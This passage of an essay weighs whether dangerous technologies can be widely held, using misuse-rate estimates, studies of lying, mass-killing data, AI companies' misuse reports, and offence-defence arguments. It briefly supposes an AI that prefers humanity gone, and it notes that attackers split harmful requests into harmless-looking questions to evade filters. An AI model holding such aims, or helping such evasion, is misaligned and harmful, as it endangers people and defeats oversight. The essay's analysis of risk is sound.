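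But vetting can be worthwhile when some holders are more dangerous than others. If everyone were equally dangerous, a check would have no one to single out. Suppose that among a million holders, a thousand each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of misuse within the year and the rest have none. The chance of at least one misuse that year is again 63%. A check that identified and excluded 99 out of every 100 dangerous people would reduce it to about 1%.

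People are also not fully independent of one another. A war or a new ideology might push many of them towards misuse at the same time, so misuses would cluster in certain years. For a given average number of misuses, this clustering makes it *less* likely that any particular year will see one. In the extreme case, where a million holders either all act or all refrain, the chance in the second row falls from 63% to one in a million. Imitation is different because it adds misuses, unless the first one kills everybody. Bostrom expects that after one city had been destroyed, the idea would occur to people everywhere.

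A larger problem is that nobody knows p. Suppose we are 90% sure that no one would misuse a certain device, but think there is a 10% chance that p is one in a hundred million. The average value of p is then one in a billion, and the formula for eight billion holders again gives 99.97%. But the actual chance of disaster is about 10%, because we are 90% sure that no one would misuse the device. Treating a rough average as a known rate therefore exaggerates the chance of disaster. Still, a 10% chance of losing everyone is far too high, and the only way to find out which case is true would be to hand out the devices.

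For the formula, p also has to be the chance that a holder both tries and succeeds, since someone who wants to do something terrible may fail. According to *Existential Terrorism*, a study of whether terrorists could destroy humanity, violent groups that wanted to do so have had far more ambition than capability. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, hoped to bring about the apocalypse and pursued chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve gas sarin killed thirteen people and injured thousands, as the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* recounts.

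Incompetence has therefore protected us, but only while the technology is hard to use. If one person in a million tried to destroy the world each year and one attempt in a million succeeded, someone in a population of eight billion would succeed about once every 125 years. If a device worked for anyone who switched it on, any of the 8,000 people who tried each year could succeed. This is why the efficiency in Huemer's first step matters as much as the potency.

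Finally, the chance of at least one misuse is the right thing to calculate only if one misuse is enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom argues that if anybody could make a hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, civilisation would be in grave danger. Devastating it would take hundreds of bombs, but the bombers wouldn't have to know about each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky bomb, he thinks most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could spend the year making a germ that would kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. So a technology can be too dangerous either because moderate harm is extremely easy or because extreme harm is moderately easy.

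### Why the argument doesn't ban cars

A few drivers deliberately run people over, and with enough drivers, somebody is certain to do it. If certainty of misuse were enough reason to withhold a technology, no one could have a car or a kitchen knife.

Suppose one driver in 100,000 deliberately or recklessly kills one person each year. A city with 100,000 drivers would have about one such death a year, and a country with 100 million would have about a thousand. The country has more deaths, but it also has proportionally more people who can drive to work or reach a hospital. On average, each additional driver adds the same benefit and the same hundred-thousandth of a death a year. So if cars are worth having in the city, they are worth having in the country, and the larger number of drivers gives no reason to withhold cars beyond the ordinary weighing of harms and benefits.

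Suppose one person has a device that would kill everyone, and the chance that they use it is one in a billion a year. That person is 10,000 times less likely to misuse the device than the driver is to misuse the car. But using it would kill eight billion people, so even this holder causes eight expected deaths a year. Hardly anything a private person could do with such a device would be worth that. Expected deaths also understate how much worse the device is than the car, because nobody would be left to learn from the disaster.

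The argument from numbers can therefore justify restricting people who are almost all innocent, even if the harm prevented must be clearly greater than what they lose. Whether it does depends on the size of the harm. Restriction can be justified even when p is tiny if a single misuse would be catastrophic, whereas near-certain misuse is only a weak reason to restrict a technology if each misuse is a small, local tragedy. Most technologies lie somewhere between the car and the device, so we need to estimate their harms and benefits.

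People may reason about the middle cases as if they were the extreme one. Hanson cites the legal saying that bad cases make bad law, and worries that policies designed around very unlikely disasters may turn out badly. His warning is fair for a technology that only resembles a black ball in some respects, but it would be a poor reason to let people keep a technology that somebody had shown to be a real black ball.

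### Holders who mean well

Even someone who is trying to help might cause a disaster. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, discuss groups whose members care only about the common good and can each act without the others' agreement. In 1859, plenty of people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, did so because he thought a few could do little harm and would provide some hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

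Each member of a group estimates the value of an action, with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the action is harmful by an amount equal to a typical error (one standard deviation). A single person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% among four people and 97% among twenty. The most optimistic member decides whether the action happens, even though the group's average estimate may be quite accurate.

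Background checks can't solve this problem because they screen for bad intentions, which these people don't have. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which such people should become less willing to act alone. They might share their evidence, take a vote, or follow an existing law or custom. If they can't communicate, each can require a larger margin of safety before acting. On one set of assumptions, four people should each act only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in estimating it.

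The obvious objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They concede that it is not at all clear that history would have gone better if everyone had conformed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. On this view, people are already too inclined to defer to one another. In weapons technology, where caution is needed, the harms are widely understood, and well-meaning individuals are only a small part of the problem.

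The examples are good, but they don't all bear on very powerful technology. If Semmelweis had been wrong about washing hands, the doctors could have stopped, whereas Austin couldn't take back the rabbits he had released. The case for conformity is strong when a mistake would be both enormous and irreversible, and much weaker when others can correct it.

Sharing a secret is also irreversible, which makes secrecy an unreliable way to withhold a power. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. They may have been right, but the N must include everyone who knows such a secret or can work it out, and any one of them can make it public if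 they decide the world should know.

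## How many people would misuse such a power?

Governments and companies have some control over N, the number of people who hold a dangerous power. They have much less control over p, each holder's chance of misusing it in a given year. Nobody can measure p directly for a power that nobody has yet, so the best available evidence is how people behave with the powers they already have.

That evidence bears on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that many people would abuse a great power for money, revenge or sex, and the second is that a very few would use it to kill on an enormous scale. Half of humanity could fit the first description and only a dozen people the second, but the argument from numbers depends mostly on the second.

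### The Ring of Gyges

The classic statement of the first claim is in Plato's *Republic*. Glaucon, one of the speakers, tells of a shepherd who serves the king of Lydia and finds a gold ring on a corpse. The ring makes him invisible when he turns its setting inwards. He gets himself sent to the palace, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving such a ring to a just man and another to an unjust man. He thinks both would steal from the market, enter any house, and kill or free from prison anyone they liked, and so be "like a god among men". On his view, people behave justly only because they can't get away with injustice.

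Socrates eventually answers that we ought to be just whether or not we have the ring. That doesn't address Glaucon's prediction, which is about what people *would* do.

### Cheating when nobody can see

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people cheat when they can't be caught. In a typical experiment, participants roll a die where nobody else can see it, report the number and receive that many dollars. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied, but knows how a large group of honest people would score, so a group that reports too many sixes must include some liars.

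*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. Participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Where the top payment was a dollar, honest reporting would typically have earned them 50 cents on average, and they took 62 cents. If they had cared only about money, they would all have reported the best outcome and taken the full dollar.

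*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) reviewed 565 experiments with 44,050 participants and estimated how many people lied, as well as how much money they gained by lying. When participants flipped a coin in private and only one side paid, 66% reported a win. Half should have won, so about 30% of the losers lied. For dice, the review used the share of people who reported the lowest roll. About 17% should roll a one, so if only 8% report it, roughly half of those who rolled a one must have lied. By this method 52% lied, but that is an upper estimate because people are most tempted to lie when they roll a one. In a third kind of experiment, participants could send a stranger false advice that earned the sender money at the stranger's expense, and 51% did.

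Abeler and colleagues concluded that people lie surprisingly little. This is consistent with these figures because many people lie a bit but few lie as much as they can. Some people who roll a two, for instance, report a five. The two reviews draw on many of the same experiments, so they aren't independent confirmation of each other. Gerlach and colleagues reviewed mostly student samples and found signs that journals had published the more striking results and left out others.

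Glaucon was therefore wrong that nobody would stay honest, but he was right that appearances matter. In new experiments with more than 1,600 people, Abeler and colleagues found significantly less lying when a computer recorded the true outcome. Raising the true chance of winning from 10% to 60% increased the share who lied by almost 30 percentage points, presumably because liars then had less reason to worry about looking suspicious, and an invisible shepherd would have none.

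The obvious weakness of these experiments is that no one could gain more than about $50 by lying. Up to that amount, larger prizes made almost no difference, and some evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with this. In 2019, Alain Cohn and colleagues reported handing in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner about 40% of the time when the wallet held no money, and 51% of the time when it held about $13.

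Neither $13 nor $50 is a kingdom, however, and a lie about a die usually costs nobody but the experimenter. So the experiments support Glaucon's claim only in a mild form: perhaps a third to a half of people will take a small unfair advantage if they think nobody can tell. They can't show how many would rob a bank, still less how many would commit murder. (What rulers and officials do with real power is better evidence about high stakes, but it bears mainly on whether to trust custodians.)

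People don't need a magic ring or advanced technology to commit murder. Almost every adult has a kitchen knife and could kill someone with it. Yet the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime counted about 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021, or one victim for every 17,000 people. So the fact that many people are willing to cheat is very weak evidence of how many would be willing to kill.

### Mass killings and deliberate crashes

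The rate is much lower still for killers who want many victims. A database kept by the Associated Press, *USA Today* and Northeastern University counts mass killings in the United States, in which four or more people die within 24 hours, not including the killer. There have been about thirty a year since 2006, in a country of some 260 million adults. Many happen within a family. Only about half a dozen a year are public shootings, where the victims are often strangers.

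Airline pilots are a better guide to what happens when we give a lethal power only to people who have passed a check. They train for years and have regular medical examinations, and on any working day they could kill everyone on board. In March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot at the German airline Germanwings, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing himself and 149 other people. He had hidden his mental illness from his employer. The reinforced door that kept the captain out was a kind airlines installed after 2001 to protect pilots from hijackers.

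Official investigations point to a deliberate act by a pilot in five airliner crashes since 1982, although Egypt rejects the American findings about one of them. Three more cases are disputed or unsolved, including the Malaysia Airlines flight that vanished in 2014. The training company CAE put the number of active airline pilots at about 290,000 in 2017, and there were far fewer in the 1980s. If the average was around 200,000, the total since 1982 is about nine million pilot-years.

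| Event | Cases | Out of | Rough yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot deliberately crashes | 5 to 8 since 1982 | 9 million pilot-years | 1 in 1 to 2 million |
| Mass killing, US | about 30 a year | 260 million adults | 1 in 9 million |
| Public mass shooting, US | about 6 a year | 260 million adults | 1 in 40 million |
| Known plot to kill most of humanity | 2 since 1970 | 330 billion person-years | 1 in 165 billion |

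Pilots are the people we check most carefully, yet they have the highest rate in the table. A suicidal pilot already controls a plane, whereas most suicidal people have no easy way to kill a hundred others, so the higher rate doesn't mean that pilots are worse people. The comparison suggests that ease matters at least as much as character, and that even good vetting leaves a p of around one in a million when a single bad month is enough to lead to misuse. A second pilot presumably prevents some crashes, so the rate for people acting alone might be higher.

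But none of these pilots tried to kill as many people as possible. They seem mostly to have wanted to die, and not to have cared enough about who died with them. It is hard to know how many of them would have accepted the death of everyone on Earth.

Vetted people have also misused things more dangerous than aircraft. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. But a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

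### Groups that wanted almost everyone dead

The last row of the table rests on just two cases. In 1972, police in Chicago arrested two students who had planned to wipe out humanity with disease and repopulate the world with a small group of their own choosing. They came nowhere near succeeding. The other case is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Nielsen writes that it tried to develop or acquire weapons that would kill nearly all humans, and he thinks making such weapons is probably far easier now.

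Counting the individuals who would misuse such a power can be misleading, as Aum shows. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, and most of them knew nothing about the weapons. Prosecutors charged nearly 200 people, and Japan executed thirteen in 2018. So perhaps 2% of the members took part in the cult's crimes, and fewer still in its plans for mass death. Most of those people would probably never have killed anyone if they hadn't met its leader, Shoko Asahara, who gathered chemists, doctors and money to carry out his idea. If the weapon had been easy to make, he wouldn't have needed them, and none of them would have had a chance to refuse.

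Two plots in more than fifty years, among an average of about six billion people, is a very low rate, but it almost certainly underestimates how many people would misuse such a power. Some plots must have ended before anybody noticed them, and people seldom plan what they believe to be impossible. Someone who hates humanity but can't build a doomsday device will most likely do nothing or carry out a shooting instead. One of the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 wrote in his journal that nobody should survive, meaning all of mankind, but he appears in the table, if at all, only as a school shooter.

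### Asking people whether they want it all to burn

Because plots are so rare, researchers have asked people about destructive wishes instead. In *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) report eight American surveys with 10,921 participants in total. They define the "need for chaos" as a desire to destroy the established order and begin again, and they expect to find it in people who crave status and feel pushed aside. Participants rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with seven statements. One was "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". Another was about enjoying the thought of a natural disaster that kills most of humanity so that a small group can start all over, an idea very close to what the Chicago students had planned.

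According to the abstract of an early version of this research from 2018, posted by the Social Science Research Council, chaotic motives had some influence on up to 40% of Americans. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that 40% of respondents *did not disagree* with the thought "just let them all burn" about political and social institutions. That figure is less frightening than it sounds, because it includes people with no opinion, and people who want to let Congress burn are usually expressing a complaint about it.

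A later study of four English-speaking countries found a lower figure, about 20%. In a statement quoted by PsyPost (2022), the researchers said that a considerable fraction of those people imagined rebuilding institutions without violence and did not want destruction for its own sake. Kevin Arceneaux, one of the researchers, told *Science News* in *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* that a small group scores highest and wants both to burn society down and to destroy beautiful things, while a slightly larger group are "rebuilders".

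Average scores on the Need for Chaos scale are low. In a sample of 1,004 American adults, Petersen and colleagues found a mean of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, gave a translation to 817 German speakers, whose mean works out to about 0.10 on the same range. Each of the seven statements drew the strongest possible disagreement from at least half of them. Their sample was not representative and leaned slightly to the political left. The scores seem to measure something real, since people who scored higher were also more inclined to justify political violence.

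Answers at the top of the scale are a problem when estimating p, because some people who fill in surveys for money don't read the questions, and others find it funny to tick the worst answer. Suppose one respondent in twenty clicks at random on a seven-point scale where three of the points mean agreement. About 2% of the sample will then seem to agree with any statement, however monstrous. The article *Careless Responding* warns that studies which fail to exclude such people often produce false or inflated findings.

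As precautions, some of the American surveys excluded people who failed attention checks, and Petersen and colleagues added two statements in favour of order to catch people who agree with everything. The distribution of scores stayed much the same. In the German study, though, answers to those two statements were only weakly related to answers to the other seven, so Bertrams and Krispenz suspect that the two statements measure indifference to rules instead.

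The main problem, which better checks would not solve, is that the sample is too small. If all 10,921 Americans had answered honestly and none had wanted humanity dead, we could conclude only that the true share was probably below about one in 3,600. The argument from numbers depends on rates a thousand or a million times smaller. We can learn something from surveys about where destructive wishes come from, but we can't use them to count the people who would act on those wishes.

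### Who the destroyers might be

The philosopher Émile Torres (2016) complained in *Who would destroy the world?* that people who study threats to humanity had written a great deal about dangerous tools but surprisingly little about who would use them. Torres separates those who would kill large numbers of people from those who would want to end the species. IEET's *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* lists at least four kinds of agent in the second group, including an artificial intelligence that prefers us gone or is indifferent to us. Torres's later work on "omnicidal" agents, who would kill everyone, includes religious groups who think they must bring about the end of the world, radical environmentalists who think the planet would be better off without us, people who would end all life to end suffering, and lone killers with a grudge against everybody.

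Listing the types of people who might misuse such a power doesn't show how many there are, but it can help correct an estimate. Aum and the Chicago students both expected to survive, so a device certain to kill its user might not have tempted them. It might tempt someone who wants to end suffering and has no reason to want survivors. Most of these beliefs are legal and hard to detect, and a background check that looks for convictions would miss them.

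The astronomer Milan Ćirković makes a different criticism. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment written for the journal *Global Policy*, he argues that Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" is no more constant than the richest 1%. He wants researchers to ask what makes someone join it, and suggests that totalitarianism does. His example is Ye Wenjie, a Chinese astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who watches Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. If Ćirković is right, heavy surveillance meant to stop the residual could enlarge it.

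That would count against watching everybody all the time. But a novel is weak evidence, and the two real plots don't fit the theory well, since Aum and the Chicago students both came from democracies. Ćirković may still be right that p depends on how societies treat people, so a rate from the past fifty years may not hold for the next fifty.

### Sotos's model

The boldest attempt to turn all this into a forecast comes from John Sotos, a physician, who wanted to know how long technical civilisations last. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, multiplies two quantities that correspond to N and p: the number of people or groups who could end civilisation, and the yearly chance that each of them does. A civilisation then has an even chance of lasting about

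0.7 ÷ (N × p) years.

If a million people hold the power and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of misusing it in any year, the chance that at least one of them has misused it reaches 50% after about 700 years. The wait is shorter if the number of holders grows. For example, growth of 1% a year would cut a wait of 600 years to about 190.

Sotos at least has data for N. He searched a database of medical research and found about 1.5 million people who had published on genetic techniques over eight years, almost 180,000 of whom had written five or more papers. He uses them as a stand-in for the people who could exploit a dangerous genetic method if someone discovered one. He concedes that far fewer are engineering organisms today.

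He has no such data for p. He tries values such as one in ten million and one in a billion, and says that keeping p below one in a billion for a million people is "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". The pilots make this look plausible, but the rarity of known plots makes it look too pessimistic, so his forecast of decades to centuries could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. He adds that someone may learn the skill *in order to* end civilisation, and that a single such person is enough. Any estimate should therefore use the p of people who seek out the power, which may be higher than average.

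### What AI companies have caught

Companies that run AI services can see what their users ask for, and some have published reports of misuse. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than forty networks of malicious users since February 2024. In January 2025 Google reported that government-backed hackers from more than twenty countries had used its Gemini models, largely for research, coding and writing. Anthropic described one criminal who used its model Claude in 2025 to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November 2025 the company reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty targets and got into a few of them.

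Nearly all of these cases are about money, spying or propaganda, as Glaucon would have expected. They support the first claim, that people abuse power for gain, but provide little evidence about the second.

One case from 2026 is much closer to the second claim. In February a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then disclosed that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June because of violent content. Its staff had considered telling the police but decided that the activity didn't meet the company's threshold. The company had no reliable way to tell the shooter from the many other users who write violent things and never hurt anyone.

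We can't work out how rare misuse is by dividing forty networks by the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT every week. A network may be one person with fifty accounts or a government office with fifty staff. The companies publish only the cases they consider instructive, and they find only what their filters catch. A careful attacker may split a plan into harmless-looking questions, or run an open-weight model at home, where no company can see anything. Misuse can also be overcounted, because novelists, students and frightened people ask about terrible things. And fewer people ask when they expect a refusal, so the number who ask doesn't show how many would act if the model simply helped.

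### A range for p

For a power that is within easy reach and could kill up to a few hundred people, the pilot cases suggest a p of about one in a million a year, even after vetting. The rate should be lower for a power that would kill nearly everyone. If one in ten of those pilots would have been willing to do that, it would be between one in ten million and one in twenty million. The two known plots give a rate of one in 165 billion, which is probably too low because an easy device would tempt people who now see no point in trying. A defensible range is from one in ten million to one in a hundred billion a year, assuming that the device works for anyone who tries it.

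How much this enormous range matters depends on N. If all eight billion of us had the device, we would expect 800 uses a year at the top of the range and one about every twelve years at the bottom. Universal access would be a disaster at either end. If only Sotos's 180,000 experienced researchers had it, we would expect one use about every 55 years at the top and about every half a million years at the bottom. We therefore don't have the evidence to tell whether a large vetted group could safely hold such a power.

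Some of this evidence could be collected. Investigators could examine the writings of mass killers and failed attackers to see how many wanted to kill only particular victims and how many would have killed everyone, which would test the guess of one in ten. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs could report deliberate misuse and near misses together with the number of staff who had access, as aviation authorities can for pilots. AI companies could publish how many *distinct people* made serious attempts to get help with mass killing, out of how many users. They could use the same definition every year and have outsiders check a random sample for cases the filters missed.

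If reliable checks covered 100 million users for a year and found no serious attempt, the rate among those users would probably be below about one in 33 million, and the top of the range would have to come down. The estimate for people in general would have to fall less, because anyone serious about killing millions has a good reason not to discuss it with a company that is watching.

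## Could defences, liability or better character make wide access safe?

That range for p is based on the assumptions that every attack would succeed, that dangerous people could get hold of the device, and that people will stay roughly as they are. But good defences could make most attempts fail. Sellers might turn dangerous customers away if they had to pay for any harm their customers did. Education or medicine might reduce the number of people who want to do harm. If any of these worked well enough, nearly everyone could have very powerful technology without a disaster, and Huemer would have the better alternative to tyranny that he asked his readers for.

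### When both sides spend more

How dangerous a technology is in many hands depends on its offence-defence balance, or how hard it is to do harm with it compared with preventing or repairing that harm. Military writers often express the balance as a ratio. If an invader must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) object in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the ratio can change when both sides spend more, so the invader might need more or less than $6 million to defeat a defender who has spent $2 million.

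A wall along half of a border is nearly useless because invaders can go round the end, so spending twice as much to wall the whole border makes it far more than twice as effective. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and in 1940 the Germans came through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

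Their model of attacks on software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that would let an attacker in, and attackers and defenders search for them separately. The defenders repair whatever they find, so the attackers can use only what the defenders have missed. If the attackers find A flaws and the defenders find D, the attackers can expect to have

A × (1 − D/100)

usable flaws. When both sides search equally hard, this number rises and then falls.

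| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attackers can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

So a tool that makes it easier for everyone to search for flaws helps attackers at first and defenders later. A head start also helps defenders. If they have found 90 flaws by the time the attackers find 50, the attackers can expect only 5 usable ones instead of 25. This is a good reason to give defenders a new model first, as Anthropic did in April 2026 under Project Glasswing.

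The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently and that programmers add no new ones in the meantime. New flaws would help the attackers, but if both sides used the same tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defenders.

The pattern doesn't hold for every weapon. Defenders have to cover every point of attack, and with missiles they probably can't. If they fire one interceptor at each missile and one interceptor in ten misses, one missile gets through out of ten, and a hundred out of a thousand. Firing many more interceptors wouldn't help much, because they would get in one another's way.

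We have to judge one technology at a time whether defence can keep up with attack. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer calls defence "generally a losing game", because destroying things is easier and cheaper than protecting them. He treats missiles as the typical case. When the Soviet Union was considering a missile defence system, he recalls, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that America would simply build more missiles. It was cheaper to build any number of missiles than a system that could destroy them. Huemer is right about missiles, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis supports him. But once someone has repaired a flaw in a program, no attacker can use it, however many there are.

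### Dangers and antidotes

Some optimists reply to this pessimism that we should invent things faster. They think every black ball in Bostrom's urn has an antidote among the white ones. A cheap vaccine might make an engineered germ harmless, for example, and settlements on other planets would make it much harder to kill everyone. If so, drawing many balls at once makes us more likely to have the antidote when we need it, and drawing faster shortens any wait. Suppose a danger with no antidote brings a 10% risk of disaster each year. If the antidote arrives ten years after the danger, the chance of disaster is 65%. If we invent things twice as fast, the wait is five years and the chance is 41%.

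An antidote doesn't protect people until they have it. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere and all the time. A defence can also come too late. When a reader raised the idea of spreading to other planets, Huemer agreed that this would make us very hard to wipe out, but said we seem much closer to technology that could destroy the world than to permanent settlements anywhere else.

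Bostrom would rather change the order in which we invent things, by slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He calls this principle differential technological development. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for bombs that are easier to build. He would encourage work on better ways to monitor disease outbreaks. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for something similar in 2023 under the name "defensive acceleration", though his version relies more on markets.

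Nielsen shares the aim but thinks neither of them has explained how to make defence profitable. Much of safety is a public good. A company that cleans the air in a railway station protects thousands of strangers who pay it nothing, so companies will supply too little clean air. Nielsen suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to third parties, including harm from AI models that a company has released for anyone to run.

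People also disagree about what counts as a defence. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, mentions the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s. It was meant only to stop missiles, but a country that no longer feared retaliation might have been more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who gives it only to his own side. Nielsen still thinks imperfect defences are worth having, like the locks on his house, which he says wouldn't stop a determined burglar. That reasoning is sensible for burglary but less reassuring when one attacker who gets past the defences could kill everybody.

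### Proving that software is safe

Defence looks most promising in software. Testing can find flaws but can't show that none are left, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Until recently such proofs took far too long for most purposes. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. But AI models can now write proofs that a computer can check, which should greatly reduce the work.

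A proof takes the defenders straight to the bottom row of the table, but only for the kind of flaw it covers. A proof that a program can't crash with a memory error, for instance, won't stop an employee from giving away a password. A repaired program also doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it.

Defenders will therefore probably win in well-maintained systems, while hospitals and waterworks that run old software stay vulnerable for years. Owners can restore files lost in an attack from a backup, but if an attack causes a long power cut in winter, people die. So defences could make it safe to give the public strong tools for finding flaws, provided defenders have a head start and the systems people's lives depend on are among the first to be repaired.

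### Protecting people from disease

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with germs to later work, but their idea of gaps in a wall applies here too. Vaccinating everyone against one germ closes one gap, but somebody who can design germs may choose a different germ. Protecting people also takes longer than protecting computers. Covid-19 vaccines came fast, yet the first approvals for general use came about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

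The philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that it is much easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same extent. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card. Smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, and eradicating it took a programme that ran from 1967 to 1977 and had to reach every country. They think a deliberate release could kill as many people much more quickly.

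The bioethicist Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, finds Persson and Savulescu's claim absurd, since a vaccine that ends a disease may save more lives than the disease ever took. They answer that an attacker doesn't have to use smallpox. That reply is enough for the question of access, because even if vaccines save more lives than germs take over the centuries, we still have to survive the first outbreak.

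Defenders can stop an outbreak without preventing every infection. If each infected person would normally infect three others, the outbreak shrinks once precautions stop more than two-thirds of those infections. Clean indoor air, good masks and early detection also work against many germs, including new ones, so they protect more broadly than a vaccine does. But if each person would infect ten others, precautions would have to stop more than 90% of infections, and keep doing so nearly everywhere. No country has built defences that could reliably do that, and until countries do, the hope of better defences can't justify giving everyone the means to design a germ.

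Defence is harder against a bomb that destroys a city in an instant, because it leaves no time to limit the damage.

### Making sellers pay

Matthew Skene, one of Huemer's readers, proposed another solution in the comments on *The Case for Tyranny*. He wanted heavy liability for those who make and sell dangerous things. If gun sellers had to pay for wrongful deaths, he thought, they would insist on knowing everything about a buyer, and we would have the best system of background checks ever overnight. (Since 2005, US federal law has done nearly the opposite, by protecting gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns.)

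Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect. Most countries already require drivers to insure against the harm they do to others. If the same rule applied to this technology, nobody could lawfully own it without a policy. Insurers would have to pay for their customers' misuse, so they would have a reason to investigate them, charge the risky ones more and refuse the worst.

In the earlier example, a thousand of the million holders are dangerous, and together they cause about one misuse a year. If each misuse does $100 million of damage, the sellers owe $100 million a year, or $100 per customer. Checking every customer at $50 each costs $50 million. If the checks exclude 99 out of every 100 dangerous people, they save $99 million, so the sellers will pay for them without being required to. If a misuse does only $10 million of damage, the checks cost more than they save, and the sellers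 will add $10 to the price instead.

Sellers would probably also refuse too many innocent people, because a shop that turns away an amateur goldsmith loses only the profit on a bottle of acid, while one that sells to a bomber may go bankrupt. Liability therefore leaves vetting to companies, which may reject people for bad reasons and never tell them why.

A more serious problem is that nobody can pay more than they have. A company worth $10 billion loses everything whether its product does $10 billion of damage or $10 trillion, so it has no financial reason to take extra care to avoid the larger disaster. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Insurance raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Japanese law made the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant liable without limit, but after the 2011 accident the company couldn't pay and the state had to rescue it. Nobody could enforce liability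 for a disaster that ended civilisation, because no courts would remain.

The threat of a lawsuit can't deter an owner who expects to die. Making the seller liable works better here, because the seller can still be sued after the killer is dead. But there may be no seller to sue when someone builds a weapon at home, and if the weapon came from a downloaded AI model, the law would have to hold the model's developer responsible.

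A tax that sellers or owners paid in advance would avoid the problem of bankruptcy. Nielsen raises the possibility of an "AI danger tax", which he compares to a carbon tax. To set the right tax, though, a government would have to know p. If each life is valued at $10 million, each holder of the device that could kill all eight billion of us would owe $8 billion a year at the top of the range for p and $800,000 at the bottom. The government couldn't tell which was correct, but it would hardly matter, because either tax would prevent almost everyone from having the device.

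Liability is therefore a good remedy when a company and its insurers could pay for the damage from the worst misuse and checks can identify many of the dangerous buyers. Strong acid and most drones probably meet both conditions, but a machine that could make a plague doesn't.

### Making people better

Persson and Savulescu think we may have to change people themselves. For most of history, humans lived in small groups and could affect only what was near them, and our moral feelings still suit those conditions. Technology has changed much faster than we have. They expect the means to wipe out all life on the planet to reach many people, possibly millions, before 2100, and even a tiny proportion of immoral people among them would be too many.

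Moral teaching has improved people only modestly since the time of Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates, so Persson and Savulescu want scientists to look for drugs, genetic changes or other biological means of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. They call this moral bioenhancement. As evidence that it could work, they cite studies of identical twins that suggest these traits have a biological basis. They also argue that women are on average more empathetic and less violent than men, so one method would be to make men more like women in those respects. They don't want science to stop, because finding such methods will take more research, but they admit that the search may take too long.

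Harris thinks the only reliable ways to improve character are old ones, such as education and good parenting, together with anything that improves people's thinking generally. Persson and Savulescu reply that knowing what is right isn't enough, because people often know it and fail to do it. This is plausible about someone who means to give more to charity and never does, but it fits would-be destroyers less well. Some members of Aum Shinrikyo apparently believed that killing people could save the victims' souls. More determination to do what they thought right would have made these members worse, though more sympathy for the victims might have stopped them.

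### The God Machine

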